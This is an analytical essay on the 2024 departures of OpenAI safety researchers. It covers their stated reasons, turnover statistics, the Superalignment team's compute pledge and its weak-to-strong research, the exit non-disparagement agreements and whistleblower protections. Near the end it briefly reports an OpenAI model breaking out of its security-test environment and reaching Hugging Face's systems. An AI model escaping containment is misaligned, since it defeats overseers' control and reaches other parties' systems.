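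Krueger also warned that technology companies can weaken their critics by dividing them. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, took Krueger to be suggesting that OpenAI was doing this. Krueger had written about "tech companies in general", so the accusation is Goldman's inference, though a natural one.

Ngo had worked on AI safety since 2018 and at OpenAI since 2021. He told colleagues that the previous twelve months had left him with many unanswered questions, which made it harder for him to believe his work at OpenAI would do good in the long run. That period began with the board crisis. He thought the company was making good progress on building AGI, but he had found it much harder than expected to contribute to making AGI go well. He also said he had enjoyed the job and that there was "no single main driver" of his decision, as Data Center Dynamics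 reported. His departure should not be described as a resignation in protest, but a researcher who doubts that his work does any good has lost the main reason to work on safety from inside the company.

Brundage complained about limits on publishing. He had spent six years at OpenAI, most recently leading the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its researchers' work from so many angles, that he could no longer publish on all the topics he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped to write OpenAI's own rules, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". Toner had faced a similar problem as a director. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had rebuked her for co-writing a paper that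 implicitly criticised the company.

He gave two more reasons. It is hard to be impartial about an employer, and people were right to be suspicious of policy advice from someone with money in the industry. He had also already told the executives and the board a good deal about the gaps he saw in OpenAI's preparations. He did not say they had ignored him. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, but he still advised most people to take a job there if they could get one. He thought safety and security research in particular was well worth doing inside the company, while policy research was more often better done outside.

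OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team as Brundage left. Its economists went to work for the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and OpenAI moved the rest to other teams. Brundage was helping Josh Achiam, who was building a new Mission Alignment team, take over some of the AGI Readiness team's projects.

The break-up was Rosie Campbell's main reason for leaving. She had joined in 2021 and worked with Brundage on dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and whether AI systems might be sentient. In her farewell message she thanked OpenAI for supporting this "slightly weird" policy research, and said it broke her heart a little that she could not see a place to continue it there. She was also unsettled by changes over the previous year and by the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture.

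She gave the same account under oath in May 2026, as a witness for Musk. She testified that OpenAI had given members of the team the chance to find other jobs in the company, but she found none that would let her do the work she wanted. She said the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there. Without work like her team's, she said, it would be "difficult to achieve the mission", The Mendocino Voice reported. Under cross-examination she agreed that commercial AI products require a great deal of computing power, but said the mission did not necessarily require it.

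According to the court report, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would also disband the Superalignment team. That can't be right, because Goldman and Kahn, citing Bloomberg, reported the end of that team on 17 May. Either Campbell or the reporter conflated two closures. The mistake doesn't affect her reason for leaving, since AGI Readiness was her own team and she named it in her farewell message at the time.

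Adler was more worried about the industry than about OpenAI. He had led safety work on product launches and on more speculative long-term systems. Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Adler was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. He thought that no lab knew how to align such a system, and that even a lab that wanted to be responsible would feel pressure to speed up because its rivals could cut corners. If he was right, even successful reform inside one company would not have been enough.

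Schulman's statement is the best evidence in OpenAI's defence. He had led alignment work on products such as ChatGPT and took over as head of safety after Leike left, according to Futurism. He announced his exit on 5 August, PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Co-Founder John Schulman Joins Anthropic*, and said that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI," he wrote, adding that its leaders had been very committed to investing in it.

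Schulman had seen the budgets, so his denial should count for a lot. It is less convincing because he was a co-founder leaving on friendly terms, had held the post for less than three months, and chose to do his alignment research at a rival, Anthropic. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, reported that Schulman left Anthropic after five months but could not establish why, which makes it harder to tell what he wanted in August.

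O'Keefe also left for another job, as research director at the Institute for Law & AI. He has said that he is under no obligation to avoid criticising OpenAI, so a contract does not explain why he left without a public complaint.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, accusing both of leaking information, so their exits reveal little about the safety strategy. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers for comments. He had also sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI's defences against foreign spies were inadequate, and he said the company told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied any connection. If his account is true, managers punished him for raising concerns internally, as the inside strategy recommends, but neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute.

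That leaves Weng and the seven researchers who had left by late August, who together make up more than a third of the list. It would be a mistake to assign them a motive. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he could not speak for all of them, though he suspected that many shared his view.

Two of the seven later took a public position. In April 2025 Todor Markov, by then at Anthropic, told a court that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees", Fortune (2025) reported. His declaration accompanied a brief against OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Staffers File Amicus Brief Opposing the Company's For-Profit Transition* lists the 12 former employees behind the brief, including Jeffrey Wu. Nine of the 12 had left in 2024. Opposing the restructuring in 2025 does not mean they had resigned over safety the year before, but at least some of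 those who left quietly were dissatisfied with how Altman ran the company.

### Fourteen out of thirty

People often leave technology companies, so a list of names isn't enough to tell whether an unusual number left OpenAI. The only available count of the group these people left is Kokotajlo's estimate that it shrank from about 30 people to about 16 by late August.

He did not publish the names of the 14 who had left. Goldman's article names 12 people who left, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, and adding Aschenbrenner and Izmailov would make 14. The match may be a coincidence, because Krueger, O'Keefe and Lowe had also left by then, and a different definition of who counts would include them.

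Losing 14 of 30 people in eight months is equivalent to losing about 61% in a year. Whether that is high depends on the normal rate for people like these at OpenAI, where staff have never stayed very long. Brundage described his own six years as "pretty long by OpenAI standards". Four papers he co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 had a combined total of 29 authors from the company, and only five still worked there in October 2024. Over roughly five years, that is a loss of about 30% a year.

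At that rate, a group would lose 1 − 0.70^(8/12), or about 21%, of its members in eight months. That would be about six people out of 30, but 14 left. If each person decided independently, the chance of 14 or more leaving would be about 1 in 700, based on the binomial distribution.

The figure of 30% is itself uncertain because it comes from only 29 authors, some of whom may have written more than one of the papers. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 43% a year. The conclusion is much weaker at the upper end:

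| Assumed normal loss per year | Expected leavers out of 30 in eight months | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | about 1 in 67,000 |
| 30% | 6 | about 1 in 700 |
| 43% | 9 or 10 | about 1 in 17 |

The 30% figure may be too high an estimate of ordinary turnover. It includes Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write those papers and left to start Anthropic. Goldman says Anthropic's founders left because of concerns about safety, so the baseline already includes an earlier exodus of the kind it is meant to help detect. Without those exits, the baseline would be lower and 2024 would look more unusual.

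Kokotajlo's numbers are also uncertain. He had left in April, so by August he relied on friends and public announcements, and he was arguing a case against the company. OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and did not offer a different count. A small error would not change much. If 11 of 28 had actually left, the chance of that many departures at a 30% baseline would still be only about 1 in 50.

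How the group is defined matters far more. Goldman wrote in May that "many dozens" of employees were still working on AI safety, which is clearly a wider category than Kokotajlo's. Fourteen exits from a group of 67 would match the 30% baseline. But anyone who widened the group would also have to count the additional leavers, and nobody has published such a count.

The narrower group is the right one for judging whether the inside strategy failed, because most of the people who stop ChatGPT from helping with malware had not joined to prevent a catastrophe. But even that group's membership is unclear. Goldman lists Schulman among the AGI safety staff who left, though he worked mainly on current products until he took over from Leike. Someone compiling the list afterwards may also be more likely to remember a colleague as a safety person if that colleague resigned over safety, which would inflate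 the proportion who left.

Kokotajlo's count doesn't cover departures after August. If Brundage, Weng, Ngo, Campbell and Adler were all among the 16 he counted as remaining, the group had shrunk to about 11 by the end of the year. But some of them worked on policy or current products, so he may never have included them.

Even a departure rate well above normal would not establish why people left. OpenAI lost senior people with no particular safety role in the same months. Transformer noted that Murati, the chief research officer Bob McGrew and the research vice-president Barret Zoph all left in September, and the vice-president of people and the head of social impact had left in the spring. The company had more than doubled its staff since the board crisis and was becoming a different kind of workplace. Some of the safety researchers would probably have left such a company even if it had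 given them everything they asked for.

The 1 in 700 figure also depends on people deciding separately, which they did not always do. Sutskever's resignation was reportedly the last straw for Leike. Ngo said he was following Brundage, his former manager. If the 30 had been 15 pairs who always left together, the chance of losing seven or more pairs would be about 1 in 44. That would still be unusual, but a couple of decisions by well-liked managers could account for much of the excess.

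Kokotajlo told Goldman that the exits were not "a coordinated thing" and that people were "sort of individually giving up". Krueger's resignation supports his account, since she resigned on the same day as Sutskever and Leike without knowing that either was leaving. But people can influence each other without coordinating. Campbell, for example, stayed at OpenAI through the board crisis and the end of the Superalignment team, and left only after her manager had resigned and the company had reassigned his team's work.

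## What happened to the Superalignment team and its promised computing power?

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and closed it on 17 May 2024, less than a quarter of the way through the four years it had set for the work. Leike said as he left that the team had struggled to get computing power. His complaint should be easier to check than most of the other departing employees' complaints, because OpenAI had publicly promised the team a specific share.

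### The plan and the pledge

Sutskever and Leike argued in OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. Developers mostly make models behave by having people rate their answers. That stops working once people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one, and Sutskever and Leike said OpenAI had no solution.

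The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person. OpenAI would then run it on "vast amounts of compute" (computing power) to work out how to align more capable systems. Before anyone could trust such a system, the team had to learn how to use AI to help people evaluate other AI, and how to search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside a model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

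The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems in four years. Sutskever and Leike required a solution to come with evidence that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers. They called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success.

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to work on aligning superintelligence over the following four years. It called the new team its main research bet, but expected many other teams to contribute. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount" and said that most of the company's earlier alignment team had joined the new team.

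In the announcement, OpenAI also urged successful machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch fields and apply for jobs. A large reserve of computing power strongly attracts such people, so OpenAI could benefit from the pledge before spending anything on it.

### What the team produced

The team's best-known result is a December 2023 paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, on how a weak supervisor might control a stronger model. Superhuman models did not exist, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI.

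They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task. It then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained the large model on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to find out how well it could do at best. Their main measure was the share of the gap between the small model and this ceiling that the large model managed to close:

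performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right and the large model could get 90%. If the large model gets 75% after learning from the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap. If it had copied the small model's answers, mistakes included, it would have scored 60% and recovered none of the gap.

When a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2 trained GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. Burns and colleagues think this happens because the large model already knows a lot about the task from its earlier training, so the labels mainly have to show it which task to do. When they changed the training to reward GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even when these contradicted the labels, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

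The results were much worse on the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. The large models usually recovered only about 10% there. On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors were almost useless for training large models, though training through a chain of increasingly large models helped. Using a chain did not help with predicting preferences.

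Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in practice. They also pointed out that their models had learned from text written by people, so human-level answers may have been unusually easy to draw out, and a superhuman model's knowledge might be harder to reach. Such a model might also imitate human mistakes better than GPT-4 imitated a small model's mistakes.

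For a team five months old, this was a good start on a very hard problem. It also supports one argument for working from inside, because the experiments used GPT-4 models without their later training and the private data behind ChatGPT, neither of which outsiders had. But the basic design needed fairly little computing power. Burns and colleagues counted it as an advantage that researchers could use the design with any pair of models, including ones far from the state of the art. The paper therefore doesn't establish that the team had enough computing power for the rest of its plan.

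### Refused requests

Four days after the team closed, Kahn (2024) published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, which included accounts from about six people who knew the team's work. They all said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter.

Between budgets, OpenAI's researchers could request "flex" compute, the company's term for extra time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. The sources said that senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, then the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. According to one source, the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

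Five sources said the trouble became worse after the board crisis of November 2023. Another disputed their description and said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

Murati took part in the refusals, though she had supplied most of Sutskever's evidence against Altman. That makes it less likely that Altman's allies were punishing Sutskever's team for his attempt to remove Altman, as the first account might suggest. Fortune reported that Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side of the company, and the refusals may have been part of that job.

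A simpler explanation is that the team had lost its sponsor. Some reports said Sutskever still led the team remotely after the crisis, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and no part in directing it. They thought he had been the only member with enough standing in the company to win an argument about compute.

The lone dissenter's account, if true, would weaken the case for working from inside more than the other account does. Until the crisis, Sutskever was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a director, and few safety researchers will ever hold a stronger position. If his team was already short of computing power then, having a powerful person on the inside was not enough. The two accounts may not conflict much, though. Every source agreed that the team had never come close to 20%, which includes the four months before the crisis, and a shortage that existed from the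 start could still have become worse.

This evidence has weaknesses. The sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their equity, and people close to a team usually think it deserves more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, and he doesn't report how much computing power the team received or how often managers refused other teams. If GPUs were scarce and most requests for extra capacity failed, Superalignment may have been treated like every other team, although it was the only one to which OpenAI had made a public promise.

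### How much was 20%?

One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. The source said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. A casual reader of the announcement might have assumed, even more generously, that it meant a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would have during those years.

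An example with invented numbers illustrates the differences. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and its capacity then grew 2.5-fold a year. The table gives the units that alignment research would receive each year, with their share of the company's total capacity in brackets.

| What the pledge might mean | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
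| OpenAI's whole capacity, for comparison | 100 | 250 | 625 | 1,563 | 2,538 |
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (2%) | 5 (0.8%) | 5 (0.3%) | 20 |
| 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.4%) | 1 (0.2%) | 17 (1.1%) | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (8%) | 20 (3.2%) | 20 (1.3%) | 80 |
| 20% of all capacity | 20 (20%) | 50 (20%) | 125 (20%) | 313 (20%) | 508 |

Under the most generous reading of the pledge, the team would get about 25 times as much computing power as under the least generous. The words "secured to date" fit the first three readings much better than the last. Under the first reading, OpenAI could keep its promise exactly while alignment research's share of its computing capacity fell from 5% to 0.3%.

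The growth rate is illustrative, but even if capacity only doubled each year, the share would still fall to about 0.6%. The starting figure is also uncertain, because "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the pledge larger.

A shrinking share matters because alignment researchers need to try their methods on the newest models, and larger models take more computing power to train and run. If the computing power needed for such an experiment also grew 2.5-fold a year, 5 units would be enough for only about a sixteenth as many experiments in the fourth year as in the first.

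The vague wording also makes the sources' main claim less damaging than it sounds. If OpenAI had meant to provide 5 units a year, it owed the team a little over 4 units by the time the team closed. Members could then truthfully say they never got anywhere near 20%, even if OpenAI was exactly on schedule. If OpenAI had meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027, it owed them almost nothing when the team closed.

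The refused requests and the lack of any schedule are harder to defend. Managers who intended to hand over a fifth of the 2023 capacity could have told the team when to expect it, so that the researchers could plan. Sutskever and Leike bear some responsibility too, because they wrote the sentence. They may have expected to use their influence to settle the details later, but Sutskever then lost his.

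So OpenAI probably did not break the most literal version of its promise in those ten months. But it fell short of the expectation the promise had created, and it seems to have done so knowingly, since the team kept asking for computing power.

### The end of the team

OpenAI told Wired that its other research efforts would absorb the team's work, Quartz reported. About 25 people remained after Sutskever and Leike resigned, according to Kahn, and OpenAI moved them to other groups. The weak-to-strong paper had 12 authors, seven of whom had left the company by late August.

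Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that they wanted "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities", and that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus more on testing the models it was developing and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

That contrast is a little unfair to Superalignment. Burns and colleagues had complained that earlier research on supervising superhuman AI mostly stayed with theory and toy problems, and they designed their experiment to allow measurements on real models. The two approaches differ more in the systems they are meant for. A team can test the next release thoroughly and still not know how to supervise a system smarter than its testers.

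Ten days after the team closed, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee led by Altman and three other directors. The committee was to review the company's safety processes for 90 days and make recommendations to the full board, whereas the old team's job was to research how to control superintelligence. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) incorrectly describes the committee as a new team with the same charge as the old one.

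### What OpenAI told the senators

On 22 July 2024 five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) sent Altman 12 questions. In the first, they asked whether OpenAI still planned to honor its pledge to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating instead.

When the senators paraphrased the pledge, they left out that it covered only compute secured by July 2023, which made the promise larger. They also replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general, which made the promise much easier to keep.

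Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would keep its promise over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported. He wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team, but gave no figure for the computing power that work had received so far. Altman posted the next day that OpenAI had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV.

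OpenAI was right that it had never reserved all the compute for one team, because the original announcement said that many teams would contribute. But those teams were supposed to contribute to aligning superintelligence. In the same announcement, Sutskever and Leike described making models like ChatGPT safer as existing work that the new team would add to. The phrase "safety efforts" covers both kinds of work, including much that OpenAI would have to do anyway to sell its products, such as stopping ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this the company counts toward the promised compute.

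The wider definition would also include more recent uses of computing power. In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safeguards, including more use of AI models to monitor other models during training and testing, would add an average of 20% to the computing power needed for parts of its training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This does not fulfil the 2023 pledge, and the matching percentage is a coincidence. The new figure is an increase in the compute needed for some training runs, whereas the pledge was a share of a fixed stock of compute. Running a monitor also differs from researching how to control a system smarter than its monitors, although it may help with that research.

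### Two smaller teams

OpenAI did the same with the AGI Readiness team in October 2024, moving its members to other teams when Brundage left. According to Piedmont Exedra, Campbell testified in 2026 that the team had worried especially about "concentrations of power", in which a few companies control far too much of the world's AI capability. Such work is hard to move to another team, as Campbell found when she looked for another post at OpenAI. A product team has no obvious use for someone who studies whether its own company is becoming too powerful, though it can use someone who tests models for dangerous abilities.

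Some of AGI Readiness's projects went to Josh Achiam's new Mission Alignment team. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that this team had also been disbanded. OpenAI transferred its seven employees and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. The report seems accurate, since Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* reported that Achiam described his new role in a blog post.

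Mission Alignment's main task, according to Data Phoenix, was to explain OpenAI's mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, though it also had some responsibility for keeping the company's internal operations consistent with the mission. Despite its name, it was not a successor to Superalignment, and OpenAI did not lose a group of technical alignment researchers when the team ended. But any surviving AGI Readiness projects lost their team for the second time in about 16 months, and Achiam had left the company by August.

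### One team or many?

OpenAI's preference for spreading safety staff around the company has respectable arguments behind it. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) sets them out while covering a more recent dispute over whether OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which the company denies. Colleagues can file warnings with a central safety team and then forget them, and the team's members may be too far from the models to assess them well. Specialists who sit with the engineers can notice a problem while it is still easy to fix. Many security departments have reorganised this way and considered it an improvement.

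The argument is strongest where safety also makes the product better. Engineers quickly adopted Leike's technique of training models on people's ratings because it made chatbots more useful. But a safety specialist inside a product team usually reports to someone with a launch date. If her advice would delay the launch, she has to persuade the person who would lose most by accepting it.

Another problem is that no current product needs research on superintelligence, so some other use of the same GPUs will nearly always look more urgent when managers revise the budget each quarter. Each decision can be sensible on its own, and after four years the research still hasn't been done. This is the best reason for a separate team with computing power that managers cannot reallocate.

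A separate team also makes a broken promise easier to see. Leike could say that his team lacked compute, and several people could confirm it, because they worked on one team and everyone knew what OpenAI had promised. If the same researchers had each lacked compute in a different department, nobody could have added up the shortages and compared the total with the pledge. TNW similarly argues that when one team assesses catastrophic risks, somebody sees all the risks together, and regulators and journalists know who is responsible for a decision and can ask them about it.

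Protected budgets have drawbacks too. Chips reserved for one team may sit idle while another team has a better use for them, and at 20% of capacity the waste could be large. A team that never has to argue for its resources may also keep funding ideas that have stopped working, or lose contact with the engineers who would have to use its methods.

OpenAI's Superalignment team was separate mainly in name, so its failure does not show whether a protected team would work better. It had famous leaders and a public pledge of compute, but its compute came from the same quarterly process as everyone else's, and managers were free to refuse its requests. To test a protected team, OpenAI would have had to give it a fixed schedule of compute and let someone outside research management enforce it, perhaps the board.

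Specialists spread among the engineers are probably better at making the next model safe to release, while a protected team is better placed to work on systems that do not exist yet. OpenAI planned for both in July 2023 by keeping its existing safety staff and adding Superalignment. After May 2024, the people who had worked on the longer-term problem could pursue it only from inside teams with other priorities, if at all.

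## How did OpenAI's exit agreements limit what leavers could say?

On 17 May 2024, the day OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, Jan Leike publicly explained why he had resigned, which few of the others who had left by then had done. Later that day, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose equity probably worth millions of dollars.

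### How the agreement worked

Technology companies routinely ask staff to sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal certain information, such as how a product works. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if it is based entirely on public facts. OpenAI's exit agreement contained both, and the non-disparagement clause lasted for life. The agreement was itself secret, so people who had signed it could not explain their silence.

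OpenAI could put pressure on leavers because it paid them largely in equity. Employees assumed that once their equity had vested, meaning that they had earned it under the schedule in their contract, the company could no more take it back than it could take back last year's salary. Five days after her first article, Piper published company documents in Vox that showed otherwise. The process went roughly like this:

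1. When someone left, OpenAI sent a letter telling them to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, so the name gave no hint of a lifelong ban on criticism.
2. The offer could expire much sooner. In two cases that Piper checked, the leaver had seven days to sign a long and complex set of documents. Both asked for more time, and OpenAI's representatives pushed back. They told one that refusing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book".
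3. People who signed the non-disparagement agreement received nothing new for it. In exchange for their silence, they kept equity that they had already earned.
4. People who refused, or who signed and later broke the agreement, risked losing all of that equity.

Most leavers gave in. One former employee refused and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him he could not take part in future "tender events".

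Being barred from selling equity was nearly as bad as losing it. OpenAI is a private company, so its staff cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange and have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organises for current and former employees. The documents that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity gave it complete discretion over who could sell. A person shut out of every sale would own equity worth millions on paper and have no way to turn it into money, while OpenAI could truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

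The same documents let OpenAI reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, so current employees also had reason to fear criticising the company.

A court might have refused to enforce many of these terms. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". But a departing employee with a week to decide and most of their savings at stake could hardly count on winning a lawsuit.

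### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo decided not to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The public learned how much money he might lose after a forum user called simeon_c asked what he had passed up and suggested that AI safety funders compensate him. Kokotajlo answered that the equity was hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. TIME later put the equity at about $2 million. If both figures are right, refusing would have left the family with roughly $350,000.

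He told the forum that he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI in the future, but wasn't sure yet what he wanted to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He also didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. Refusing did not release him from the duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined. He could say that he no longer trusted the company, but he could not publish the confidential information that might have persuaded other people.

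Others in the discussion asked whether he would have done more good by signing and giving the money away. One commenter disagreed, arguing that a person who had signed such an agreement with a leading AI company should probably not hold a senior post in AI safety, especially in policy. Another defended ordinary confidentiality agreements and had signed several with OpenAI, but objected to secret non-disparagement agreements for anyone in a role where others might take their silence about a company as a good sign.

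Kokotajlo kept his equity. Piper had first reported that he had to surrender it, while OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anybody's. The two accounts can be reconciled because OpenAI withdrew the threat before his 60 days ran out. Even if he left on 1 April, he would have had until 31 May. He expected to lose the money when he refused, so keeping it does not weaken his refusal as evidence of what he believed.

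### What Altman knew

Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any document. He called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai" and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier.

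The documents that Vox published four days later make the apology harder to accept. The holding company's incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, contained the 60-day rule and the clauses on dismissed employees and tender offers. All three signatures on the signature page were Altman's. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the threat to vested equity, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. When Piper asked how the clauses had got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know.

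The papers Altman signed don't quite prove that he knew their terms. Chief executives sign a great deal that lawyers have drafted, and he may not have read these closely. If so, he put most of his staff's pay at risk without noticing, which is a poor defence for the head of a company that asks the public to trust its care. In a 2025 court declaration, according to Fortune, Todor Markov accused Altman of lying about how much he knew of the company's practices and took part in them, apparently meaning the exit agreements, though Markov was working for a rival by then.

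By Kwon's account, his team found the problem in mid-April, around the time Kokotajlo was leaving. Yet before Piper's first article appeared, Kokotajlo was still writing about "the equity I gave up". If Kwon's account is right, it seems that nobody had told Kokotajlo the company was reconsidering.

### The release and its exception

On 22 May OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee.

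Ordinary employees got the standard documents, so people with mutual agreements probably had enough standing to negotiate their own terms. The exception for them could matter a lot, because they would include the senior leavers whose experience is the best test of whether anyone can make an AI company safer from inside. OpenAI has not said who has these agreements.

Piper thought the release was a big improvement on Altman's apology but wanted OpenAI to promise that it would never shut critics out of share sales. A spokesperson told her that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". This addressed people who joined a competitor, but her concern was about people who criticised the company or refused to sign.

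It was also hard to tell whom the company had released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from soon afterwards, estimated that the agreements had silenced hundreds of former employees and noted that few had publicly confirmed being free of them. It compared the situation to secret government demands for customer data, which companies may be forbidden to mention. Some companies publish a statement that they have never received such a demand, then delete the statement if they receive one, so that readers can infer what happened.

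Former employees can similarly declare that nothing forbids them to criticise OpenAI, as Cullen O'Keefe has. A declaration is good evidence about the person who makes it, but silence is much weaker evidence about everyone else, who may be bound by a contract, busy, or reluctant to get involved.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Six signatories, all from OpenAI, stayed anonymous, including the only four who still worked there.

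The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about how dangerous their systems are, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee these companies effectively, they said, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements let employees raise their concerns only with the companies that may be causing the problem. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't cover much of what worried the signatories, because those laws protect people who report crimes and many of the practices were legal.

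They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also speak to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
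4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already promised most of the first principle two weeks earlier. The fourth would commit the company to much more. Employees would have to judge when the internal process had failed, and a company could reasonably worry that some would judge too quickly or publish material that helped its rivals. The signatories tried to limit these risks by accepting that staff should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one existed, and should never release more than necessary.

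Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sceptical of how little detail they had given. That is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence against OpenAI, since readers could not check whether the company was hiding anything serious. But the signatories were asking for permission to reveal such details, and at least Kokotajlo was still bound by confidentiality. The release of 22 May had restored people's right to criticise the company, but it did not let them disclose confidential information to support their criticism.

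In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had required staff to get its consent before sharing confidential information with federal authorities, and to give up government rewards for whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its policies protected the right to make legally protected disclosures.

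The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17. Imposing an agreement that stops people from reporting to the Commission violates this rule even if the agreement never silences anyone (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in its 2024 financial year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. But the rule protects people who tell the SEC about possible breaches of securities law, so it would not have helped a researcher who wanted to tell a newspaper that the next model was unsafe.

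### What the law now protects

The gap that the signatories described was real. The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, and the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public only if they come from government employees. Sayidali and colleagues give an example from the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing a security test broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had seen this coming and warned a government body.

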